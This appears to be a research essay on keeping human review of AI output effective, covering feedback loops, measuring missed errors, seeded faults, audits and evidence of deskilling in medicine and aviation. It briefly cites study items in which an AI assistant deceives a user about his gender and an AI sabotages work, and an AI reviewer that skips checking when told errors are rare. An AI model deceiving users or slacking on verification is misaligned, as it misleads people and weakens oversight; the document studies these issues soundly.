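Software tests and other outside checks limit how high the AI's error rate can rise if review collapses. Let *z* again be the fraction of errors missed by reviewers that these checks catch. With no review, the error rate settles at *E*/(1 + *kz*) instead of *E*. At *k* = 100, tests that find 5% of errors lower the rate from 30% to 5.0%, and tests that find 10% lower it to 2.7%. Even weak checks lower the rate this much because this AI learns so much from each correction.

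The same tests make a collapse more likely, though, if reviewers still judge the AI by the errors they find. The tests improve the AI, so reviewers find fewer errors and check less. At *k* = 100, the working state disappears once the tests find more than about 0.7% of missed errors.

Tests that find 1% of errors are then worse than no tests. Without tests, the team reviews 19% of outputs and the error rate is 6.5%, whereas with them review stops and the error rate settles at 15%. The tests have to find about 3.6% of errors to make up for the lost review. Above that, the company is better off with them even though nobody reviews outputs. At *k* = 20, review stops only once the tests find about 19% of missed errors.

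Lake models can produce the same reversal. *Coupled social economic and ecological dynamics* describes a "paradox of nutrient removal", in which removing phosphorus from a lake more effectively can increase pollution, because people become less willing to limit how much they pollute. Neither result is a reason to avoid the clean-up. In the worked example, the reversal disappears if checking follows an audit. At *k* = 100, tests that find 1% of missed errors then lower the error rate from 1.08% to 1.06%.

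These figures again assume that the tests detect every kind of error equally often. Errors that no test can detect still rise to their uncorrected level once reviewers stop checking.

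## Measuring errors that reviewers miss

Whether a team's oversight is stable or drifting depends on its catch rate, which teams can't calculate from the figures they routinely collect. Suppose reviewers find 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs and approve the other 980. The AI may have made 25 errors, of which they found 80%, or 200 errors, of which they found 10%. In both cases the approval rate is 98% and the correction count is 20.

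Examining the corrections more closely doesn't reveal the errors that reviewers missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) evaluates an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers checked how many of 316 possible mistakes flagged by the tool were real. To estimate how many mistakes the tool missed, they also inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many it found.

A reviewer's share of all corrections is also a poor measure of missed errors, because it leaves out errors that nobody caught. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with several AI agents, and the person's catches made up 18% of corrections in one experiment and 8% in the next. In the second experiment, the agents corrected many more of one another's statements, which would lower the person's share even if the person was just as alert.

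Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time without catching any errors.

### Ability and willingness to flag

A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so the catch rate also needs a companion figure. Signal detection theory uses two: the hit rate, *H*, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong, and that the reviewer flags every item above a cutoff. The impressions from sound and faulty items form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures the ability to tell them apart:

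d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645.

In an example from Gan and Gan, a team flags 50% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.645. If the same people become more willing to flag items and their false-alarm rate rises to 20%, they catch 79% of faulty items with the same d′. A manager who saw only the catch rate would think they had become much more skilled, so comparisons of reviewer skill need to use d′ or hold the false-alarm rate fixed.

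Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, use the plain difference *H* − *F*, which they call the net detection rate. It depends on the cutoff, rising from 0.45 to 0.59 in the example above, but it allows an estimate of true error. If reviewers flag a share *y* of all outputs, then

e = (y − F)/(H − F)

If a team flags 8% of outputs, with a hit rate *H* of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate *F* of 0.03, the true error rate is about 8.8%. Both rates must describe everyday review, including the items that people approve with little checking. When *H* is close to *F*, small mistakes in either rate cause large errors in the estimate.

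### AI help that cut corrections but not accuracy

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an overall accuracy figure can leave out. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each question unaided, three answered it with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The researchers treated each group of three as a committee and took its most common answer as the committee's answer.

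In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares the committees' accuracy on questions the same model got wrong when it answered alone with their accuracy on those it got right. The last column follows from the paper's other figures.

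| Committee | Overall | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76.3% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 83.6% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 77.6% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89.1% |

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 questions. Unaided committees answered about 500 of those correctly, while committees with candidate answers got only about 280 right. The committees with candidate answers did better on the questions Sonnet got right, which offset most of that loss, so overall accuracy fell by less than one point.

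Signal detection analysis suggests that the two kinds of help affected raters differently. Here a hit is a correct answer where the model was wrong, and a false alarm is a wrong answer where the model was right. With candidate answers, d′ falls from about 0.38 to 0.16, so raters became worse at telling when the model was wrong. With smaller questions, d′ stays near 0.4, so raters may have made fewer corrections only because they became less willing to disagree with the model. The calculation is rough because it pools very different tasks and some questions had more than two possible answers.

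When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but its list of candidates also included the correct one, raters who chose from the list picked the correct answer only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception. In one item, an assistant gave a user an answer that assumed he was male and then said it had no information about his gender. All three unaided raters recognised the deception, but only one of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates did.

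The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% isn't quite a fall in the catch rate, because unaided raters never saw the model's answer and so had nothing to catch. Shi and colleagues also can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, and they chose questions that AI models found hard. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters, so poorer advice may explain part of the fall.

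The researchers also caught their own mistake, which would have reversed the apparent effect of AI help on one dataset. On that dataset, the unaided committees had about seven answers per question and the assisted ones had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the unaided raters looked better than they were. Comparisons of review with and without AI need the same number of reviewers per item.

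### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a fault of the kind that matters, deliberately added to an output that has been verified as sound. The altered output goes to reviewers among real items in the usual way. The share of seeded errors that reviewers flag estimates the catch rate, *q*, and the share of verified sound items that they flag gives the false-alarm rate. The same procedure estimates skill, *s*, if reviewers have to examine every item, with plenty of time and without the AI's verdict. Dividing *q* by *s* gives the checking share, which is the share of items that reviewers examine in normal work. A team that finds 30% of seeded errors in its normal queue and 60% when required to examine every item has a checking share of about half.

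Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, seeded faults in code that an AI agent wrote for 36 programmers. The code passed the visible checks, which the programmers knew covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor substitute for seeding faults. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

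The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A team that happened to seed easier faults in the second quarter could therefore appear to improve with no change in its reviewers. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, found a similar pattern when they altered an AI's scores for teaching videos. Experts caught 29% of the two-point changes and 55% of the four-point changes. Planted faults are likely to be too obvious, because obvious faults are the easiest to invent. Copying faults from past incidents helps, but it leaves out faults that nobody ever found.

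Researchers who plant errors to test reviewers can easily forget to include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. Planting only wrong statements would not have revealed this weakness.

Reviewers may also recognise the planted items. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), item names accidentally contained the right answers, although the labeller reported not noticing. Airport security has had this problem for longer. According to *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, testers who smuggle objects past officers have to design new tests once officers learn to spot the old ones. Asking reviewers afterwards to guess which items were planted is an easy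 way to check for this.

Seeded faults, even well-hidden ones, can change the detection rate they are meant to measure. People disproportionately miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, so adding many faults to a queue could make reviewers better at finding them. Reviewers' expectations may matter too. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when told that the error rate was 3%, and always looked something up when told the true rate of 30%. The numbers may differ for people, but it would be sensible not to announce a week of heavy seeding.

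Reviewers can also notice an error without correcting it. The experts in the teaching-video study expressed disagreement with 44% of the altered scores but revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases, barely more often than when the AI was right. For the loop between review and training, a seeded error should count as caught only if the reviewer rejects or fixes the item.

Making realistic faults and verifying the items around them takes the most work. The team must also remove every planted fault before it reaches users or the training data.

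### How many seeds are enough

To detect a fall in the catch rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a team needs roughly this many seeds in each period:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detecting a fall from 75% to 55% takes 7.85 × 0.435/0.04, or 86 seeds. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes 7.85 × 0.3975/0.0025, or about 1,250.

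A team that reviews 5,000 outputs a month can easily add 86 seeds, but adding 1,250 would increase its workload by a quarter. Monthly seeding can therefore detect a collapse, but detecting slow drift requires pooling data over many months. Some airport software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling results from this software before judging individual screeners.

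The formula assumes that seeds are independent, so it gives too low a number when a few people do all the reviewing. If each reviewer sees nine seeds and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the number of seeds needed rises from 86 to about 155. Estimating d′ also requires sound items. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound items give a standard error of about 0.25 for the team with a d′ of 1.645. Using 400 sound items lowers it to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and most of the uncertainty comes from estimating their rate.

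### Blind second review

Seeding measures only the errors that somebody thought to plant. To look for natural errors, a second reviewer can examine a random sample of the same outputs, including approved ones, without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 50, including 25 that the first also found. The first reviewer caught half of the errors on the second's list, which suggests a catch rate of 50% and a total of 80 errors.

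Estimating the catch rate from the overlap between two reviewers' findings works only if they miss errors independently, and they usually won't. Suppose there are 50 obvious errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer's true catch rate is 50%, but they find about 41 errors in common, so the estimate is 41/50, or 82%. It is too high because both reviewers tend to miss the same subtle errors.

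Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily expose the errors that reviewers miss. One of the teaching videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts initially accepted it. Because raters can agree and all be wrong, Luo and Gao warn that agreement between raters doesn't measure correctness. Agreement can even fall as raters improve, if they stop labelling almost everything the same way and start finding rare problems.

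Blind review also takes more work than it first appears to. If 4% of outputs are wrong, a sample needs about 2,150 outputs to contain 86 errors. The method is best used to warn that reviewers are missing errors, because confirmed errors that the first reviewer missed are real misses however similar the reviewers are.

### Audits against known answers

Auditors check whether each output in a random sample is right by a slower method, such as running the code on difficult cases or tracing a figure to its source. This is more reliable than a second opinion. The sample must include outputs that reviewers approved, since those contain the missed errors.

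Suppose reviewers find 13 errors per 1,000 outputs, and an audit of 500 approved outputs finds 14 that are wrong. About 28 errors per 1,000 are then getting through, so the true error rate is about 4.1% and the catch rate is 13/41, or 32%. Because the audit found only 14 errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 46%, but a manager can still conclude that most errors are getting through.

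An audit depends on accurate reference answers. In the teaching-video study, one researcher settled the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments. The AI's average error was 0.55 points against those scores but 0.85 against a consensus that the experts had formed without AI. Shi and colleagues found an item where the official label made raters seem wrong to trust a model's accusation of sabotage, but the transcript contained the data theft that the model had described. The label appeared to record whether the sabotage had succeeded. Auditors should therefore work without seeing the AI's verdict, and someone should recheck a sample of their answers.

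### Later outcomes

Bugs, refunds and failed repairs eventually reveal some of the errors that reviewers approved, including kinds that nobody thought to seed. Tracking these failures takes little reviewing time, but the team has to record who approved what and link each failure to an output. It also has to wait for the failures to appear, and review may decline before they do.

Even within a single task, errors can take a long time to surface. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the typical gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 37 of 88 runs, the model traced the error to a step before the one that people had previously marked as decisive. A company that works backwards from a failure may likewise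 blame the wrong review.

Failure counts also exclude errors that never cause a visible failure, so a low count can't establish a high catch rate. If customers become less likely to complain, the count falls even if reviewers miss just as many errors.

### Early-warning signs near a threshold

As a system approaches a saddle-node bifurcation, like the one in the worked example, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If a small deviation shrinks at a rate μ, half of it is gone after 0.69/μ units of time, and the correlation between measurements one unit apart (the autocorrelation) is about e^(−μ). Under a steady stream of random disturbances, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/μ. Slower recovery, higher autocorrelation and higher variance are thus three signs that μ is approaching zero.

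In the worked example, with *k* at 20 and everything changing at the same speed, μ falls from 0.93 when *v*₀ is 0.01 to 0.23 when *v*₀ is 0.026, just below the threshold of about 0.027. A dip in checking then takes 3 units of time to recover halfway instead of 0.75, and the autocorrelation of the checking share rises from about 0.4 to 0.8. But by this time true error has climbed from 4% to 15%, and an audit would have shown this rise much earlier.

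Seen error gives no such warning. Suppose *v*₀ is 0.01 and random disturbances make the checking share vary with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. True error then varies by about 1 per 1,000 at first and about 12 per 1,000 near the threshold. But the number of errors found in a batch of 1,000 outputs becomes less variable, with its variance falling from about 13 to 8, and the autocorrelation of that number stays below 0.1.

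The AI's extra errors again offset most of a dip in checking, so the remaining variation in the count is mostly chance. The variance due to chance is about equal to the average count, so it falls as the average drops from 13 to 7.5. A manager looking for rising variance in this chart would conclude that review had become steadier.

The checking share is a better series to watch if the company can measure it across many outputs, though a log that records only whether someone opened an item will overstate it. A year of monthly figures is still too short to estimate autocorrelation precisely. With 12 values, the standard error is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so an autocorrelation of 0.4 is hard to tell apart from one of 0.8.

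The signs can also be false alarms. In the lake equation with an exponent of 3, recovery slows to about a sixth of its normal speed near the steep part of the curve, although no tipping threshold exists. Variance can rise just because the work has become more varied. The signs may also be missing when a company replaces its experienced reviewers overnight, because the system was recovering normally until they left.

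## Estimating how fast skill is lost and regained

A team that regularly tests its reviewers with seeded errors can see whether their skill is changing. To predict where it will end up, the team needs three numbers from the skill equation,

ds/dt = g h (1 − s) − d (1 − h)(s − f)

The team has to estimate the speed of forgetting (*d*), the skill floor (*f*), and the speed of learning (*g*), which after a lapse is the speed of relearning. It also has to decide what counts as practice. The equation assumes that checking an AI's work maintains the skill that checking requires, but many reviewers acquired that skill by doing the work themselves.

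Comparing people with settled habits can show the relative speeds of learning and forgetting, but not their actual values. The developers in the earlier example, who check 90% and 30% of suggestions, settle at skills of 0.92 and 0.44. These figures imply that the floor is 0.2 and that learning and forgetting are equally fast, but skill would settle at the same levels if both were ten times faster. Following people over time does give a speed, but if they keep checking a fixed share of suggestions, that speed is *gh* + *d*(1 − *h*), which combines learning and forgetting.

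### Unaided detection in colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on clinicians' skill after exposure to AI. That study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the "off" days in the three months afterwards.

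Their measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

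The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that busier doctors may find less. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies counted in the study, but the mix of patients may have changed.

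Detection on days with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant. Either a change in the patients or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would explain why both figures were lower.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The amount of practice gives this some support. The doctors did 648 unaided diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, only 18% fewer than before, and that count leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre. If skill depends on how many cases a doctor handles unaided, this drop looks small to have caused a fall of a fifth in detection, though the doctors may also have lost practice when screening stopped. The skill equation instead uses the share of work done unaided,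 which fell from 100% to about 47%.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment on breast-cancer screening in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. Expectations can change from one case to the next, so this result points to reduced effort rather than forgetting. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may spend more of their attention on exposing the whole bowel wall. That could be sensible while the software is on, but the Polish doctors did worse when it was off.

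In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite evidence that doctors move their eyes less when the software is running. They also worry about flat growths called serrated lesions, which the study left out of its detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

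### What happened when the AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio between the two unaided phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a lasting effect as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

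Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect could easily have gone undetected in Pedersen and colleagues' own data. Suppose detection fell by 6 points when the AI was removed, and the deficit then halved every four weeks. Over a four-month phase, the deficit would average about 2 points, which is roughly the standard error of the comparison.

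It's also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software. It did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that such doctors may be averse to using it. If so, they had no reason to lose skill, and the trial shows little about people who do rely on an AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a centre that installed detection software in half of its rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years regardless of the software, which could hide a loss. Together, these studies still make a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish result alone would.

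### Two half-lives from the same fall

Suppose, despite these doubts, that the whole Polish fall was lost skill and that it took 12 weeks. If detection declines exponentially towards a floor *F*, the distance to the floor halves every

12 × ln 2 / ln[(28.4 − F)/(22.4 − F)] weeks

With a floor of zero, the half-life is 12 × 0.693/0.237, or about 35 weeks. With a floor of 20%, the doctors went from 8.4 points above the floor to 2.4, so the half-life is about 6.6 weeks. Both curves pass through the two measured rates, but after a year the first gives a detection rate of 10% and the second gives 20%.

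A later measurement would help to choose between the two curves. At 24 weeks they predict rates of 17.7% and 20.7%, and telling those apart would take around 1,300 colonoscopies, even if the first two rates were known exactly. At a year, a little over 100 would be enough, although patients and workloads would have had more time to change.

With the floor kept at zero, the confidence interval for the measured fall gives half-lives from about 18 to 143 weeks. The doctors also still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided. If that practice slowed their forgetting but taught them nothing new, the half-life under total reliance would have been about 19 weeks instead of 35.

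The detection rate also depends on how many patients have an adenoma. It equals the share of patients who have one multiplied by skill, *s*, the chance that the doctor finds an adenoma when there is one. If we assume, purely for illustration, that 40% of the patients had one, then skill fell from 0.71 to 0.56, and a detection floor of 20% would be a skill floor of 0.5.

The choice of half-life affects whether the full loop is stable. In the worked example with *k* at 100, review could become unstable once skill changed about six times as fast as the AI drifted. If the AI drifts at a speed of 1 per year, a half-life of 35 weeks gives a ratio of about 1, well within the stable range, while a half-life of 6.6 weeks gives about 5.4, close to the limit.

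### Pilots and what counts as practice

Pilots have worked with automation much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off.

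The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misplaced the point at which to abandon a landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. All 16 noticed when an altimeter began to lag, but five did not check it against the other instruments and strayed from their assigned altitude. A reviewer might similarly sense that something is wrong with an AI's answer but not find out what.

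Pilots are supposed to monitor the flight computer and verify what it does, so these pilots should have been checking navigation throughout their careers, but that evidently didn't keep all of them good at navigating. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more in the simulator also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep the skill if they actively follow what the automation is doing. It could also mean that inattentive pilots make more mistakes in the simulator without having forgotten anything. The study can't separate the two explanations because these pilots hadn't taken the same test earlier in their careers.

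If Casner and colleagues are right, a review counts as practice only if the reviewer works out what the answer should be rather than just looking over the output. Ordinary training may not be enough practice. Pilots who said they sometimes practised odd instrument readings in their airline's training handled the simulated failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

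Hand skills can also fade. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) compared 27 long-haul captains, who averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who averaged 16.6. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the deviation limits for a licence test. But the captains were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

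Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, improved on this comparison by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Recent practice was a better predictor of their flying precision than total experience or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues had counted only large deviations, so their finding that hand skills were "mostly intact" is compatible with a measurable loss of precision. For a review team, the result suggests that years of experience are a poor substitute for recent checking. The recent-practice rules for pilots and reactor operators are based on the same idea.

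These comparisons of pilots with different habits can at best show how skill varies with practice. They don't show whether a short-haul pilot who moves to long-haul flights loses precision within months or over a decade.

### Skills that people stop using

Research on people who stop practising comes closer to measuring the speed of forgetting, because learning no longer offsets it. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. The average loss grew from almost nothing right after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without using the skill. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

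People lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. Reviewing an AI's output is mostly cognitive and depends on accuracy, so the skill would probably fade relatively quickly. However, the standard deviations don't translate directly into *d* or *f*, and the reviewers in this loop usually keep practising a little.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It notes that earlier reviews relied mostly on short gaps in practice and did not treat the length of the gap as a continuous variable, which is necessary to trace the curve of forgetting. It covers skills that involve movement, so its results would apply only loosely to code review.

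Detecting a floor requires at least three measurements of the same people. *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* reports such measurements for participants who learnt keyhole-surgery suturing and were then randomly assigned to keep practising or stop. The table shows median results for those who stopped, with lower figures being better.

| Measure | Before training | After training | 3 months later | 6 months later |
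|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken, seconds | 611 | 196 | 289 | 309 |
| Error score | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Overall score | 34 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The time taken rises by 93 seconds in the first three months and by only 20 in the next three. An exponential curve through these medians has a half-life of about six weeks and levels off at about 315 seconds, which would preserve about 71% of the original improvement. The error score and the overall score each keep rising at a nearly constant rate, so neither shows any sign of a floor within six months. By then, participants had lost 27% of their gain in speed but 53% of their reduction in errors.

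These calculations use medians from groups with widely varying results, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They do show that a team that timed its reviewers could conclude that their skill had stopped declining while their accuracy was still falling. The participants who kept practising scored at least as well after six months as they had after training.

Even novices can retain much of what they learn, though. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, participants kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. The confidence interval for the error figure runs from 25% to 92%, so it is compatible with almost any floor on retained skill that a modeller might choose.

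### Failing to learn

People can also fail to acquire a skill because they used AI while learning it. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students used GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions. On a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17% lower than those who had not used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such deficit.

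The 17% is a difference between two groups, not a decline from the students' earlier skill. The lower-scoring group may have learnt less without forgetting anything. In the skill equation, that would mean less practice and so less growth from *g*, and the result would tell us nothing about *d*. The difference still matters to a company whose future reviewers are learning their trade with an AI.

Programming has the same problem. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI help affected how well people learnt a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the help. But Gan and Gan point out that this is evidence about forming a skill, not about how fast an existing checking skill deteriorates. How people use the help seems to matter in both experiments, and asking for an explanation leaves more of the thinking to the learner than asking for the finished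 answer.

Pedersen and colleagues found that AI software helped the seven less experienced doctors in their study find more polyps while they used it, but they found no lasting benefit or harm after it was removed. The doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal, which was no different from the starting rate once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

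That result may also hide a missed chance to improve. Their colonoscopies in the two unaided phases were 17 months apart on average, and doctors early in their careers might have improved over that time without AI. The trial had no comparison group that could show this. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

### Fitted loss rates in four fields

Park and colleagues used findings like these to set the speed of forgetting in their model. For each of four fields, they took one reported loss and chose the speed that reproduced it. The half-lives in the last column are calculated from these speeds.

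| Field | Loss used | Fitted speed of forgetting | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 17% after 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Colonoscopy | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | 35 weeks |
| Navigation with GPS | 30% after 36 months | 0.01 per month | 5.8 years |
| Aviation | 38% after about 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

All four speeds match the formula −ln(1 − loss)/time. For colonoscopy, this gives −ln(0.79)/12, or 0.02. The formula assumes that people had no practice, that skill falls towards zero, and that forgetting caused the whole loss. The first assumption is wrong for the Polish doctors, who still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

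The education figure measures a failure to learn, as explained above. The navigation figure is based on a correlation of −0.68 between people's use of GPS and their spatial memory. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, not how far one has fallen, so it can't by itself establish a 30% loss.

For aviation, the 38% matches a result from Casner and colleagues, in which six of 16 pilots failed to fly one published heading. Park and colleagues treat the share of pilots who failed as the share of skill that the average pilot had lost. The estimated half-life then depends heavily on which task is used. It would be 24 years based on the seven pilots who misplaced the point for abandoning the landing, and more than 200 years based on the one who failed to tune a radio beacon. Even the 38% could have come from a loss that happened in the first year and then stopped.

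Park and colleagues also report that the speeds differ by a factor of about 25 between fields, but they compare a speed per session with a speed per month. If the sessions were a week apart, the factor would be about 100.

They acknowledge that estimates from a single time point have "zero degrees of freedom", so no data are left over to test the fit. They see value in the same equations working in all four fields. But with one adjustable speed for each loss, the equations would have matched almost any four losses, so the match is not evidence for the equations.

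Their analysis of school mathematics scores uses more data. Learning speeds from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted the average scores of OECD countries, at seven dates between 2003 and 2022, about equally well. Adding data from 15 individual countries narrowed the range to 0.008 to 0.038. This estimate uses internet adoption as a stand-in for how much students delegate to technology, and schools changed in many other ways over those two decades. It also describes how fast students first learn mathematics, not how fast a lapsed expert recovers.

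### How little is known about relearning

In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning determines whether a population that depends on AI goes back to working without it. Gan and Gan found no evidence that isolates how long effective training takes to restore the ability to check. Pedersen and colleagues came close by testing people after removing the AI, but they found no clear loss of skill from which people could recover.

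Park and colleagues cite the students in Bastani's study as preliminary support for their claim that lost skill is hard to regain. They write that students who kept some practice "recovered fully", while those who delegated everything had persistent deficits. But by their own account, the students who received hints never fell behind, so that group provides no evidence about how people recover from a deficit.

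Results from beginners may not apply to lapsed experts either. A lapsed expert might relearn faster than a novice learns, because some of the knowledge only needs refreshing. In that case, *g* should be higher after a lapse than during training. Huang and Vishnoi assume almost the opposite, since skill in their model grows more slowly the closer it is to zero.

A company could measure relearning directly by asking some reviewers who have relied heavily on the AI to check everything for a while. With *h* equal to 1, the forgetting term disappears and skill follows

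ds/dt = g(1 − s)

The remaining parameter to estimate is *g*. If reviewers find 50% of seeded errors at the start and 70% four weeks later, the gap to full skill has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.3. This makes *g* equal to ln(0.5/0.3)/4, or 0.13 per week, so half of the remaining gap should close every 5.4 weeks.

By the formula in the previous section, about 90 seeds in each test are enough to detect such an improvement but too few to measure its speed well, because the half-life could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 21 weeks. With 360 seeds in each test, the range narrows to about 4 to 9 weeks. The company would also need a third test some weeks later to see whether the early improvement was relearning or just the extra care people take when they know someone is watching.

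## Estimating how reliance responds and what review adds to training

To predict its future, a team needs to know two things besides how fast its reviewers lose and regain skill: how reviewers change their checking as they find fewer errors, and how much their corrections improve the next version of the AI. In the worked example, the change in checking largely determines whether review can collapse permanently. There is a fair amount of evidence about this change because companies log approvals, but much less about how much corrections improve the AI.

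### Why people check less

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people who use automatic systems and decision aids. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Even when it was unreliable, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

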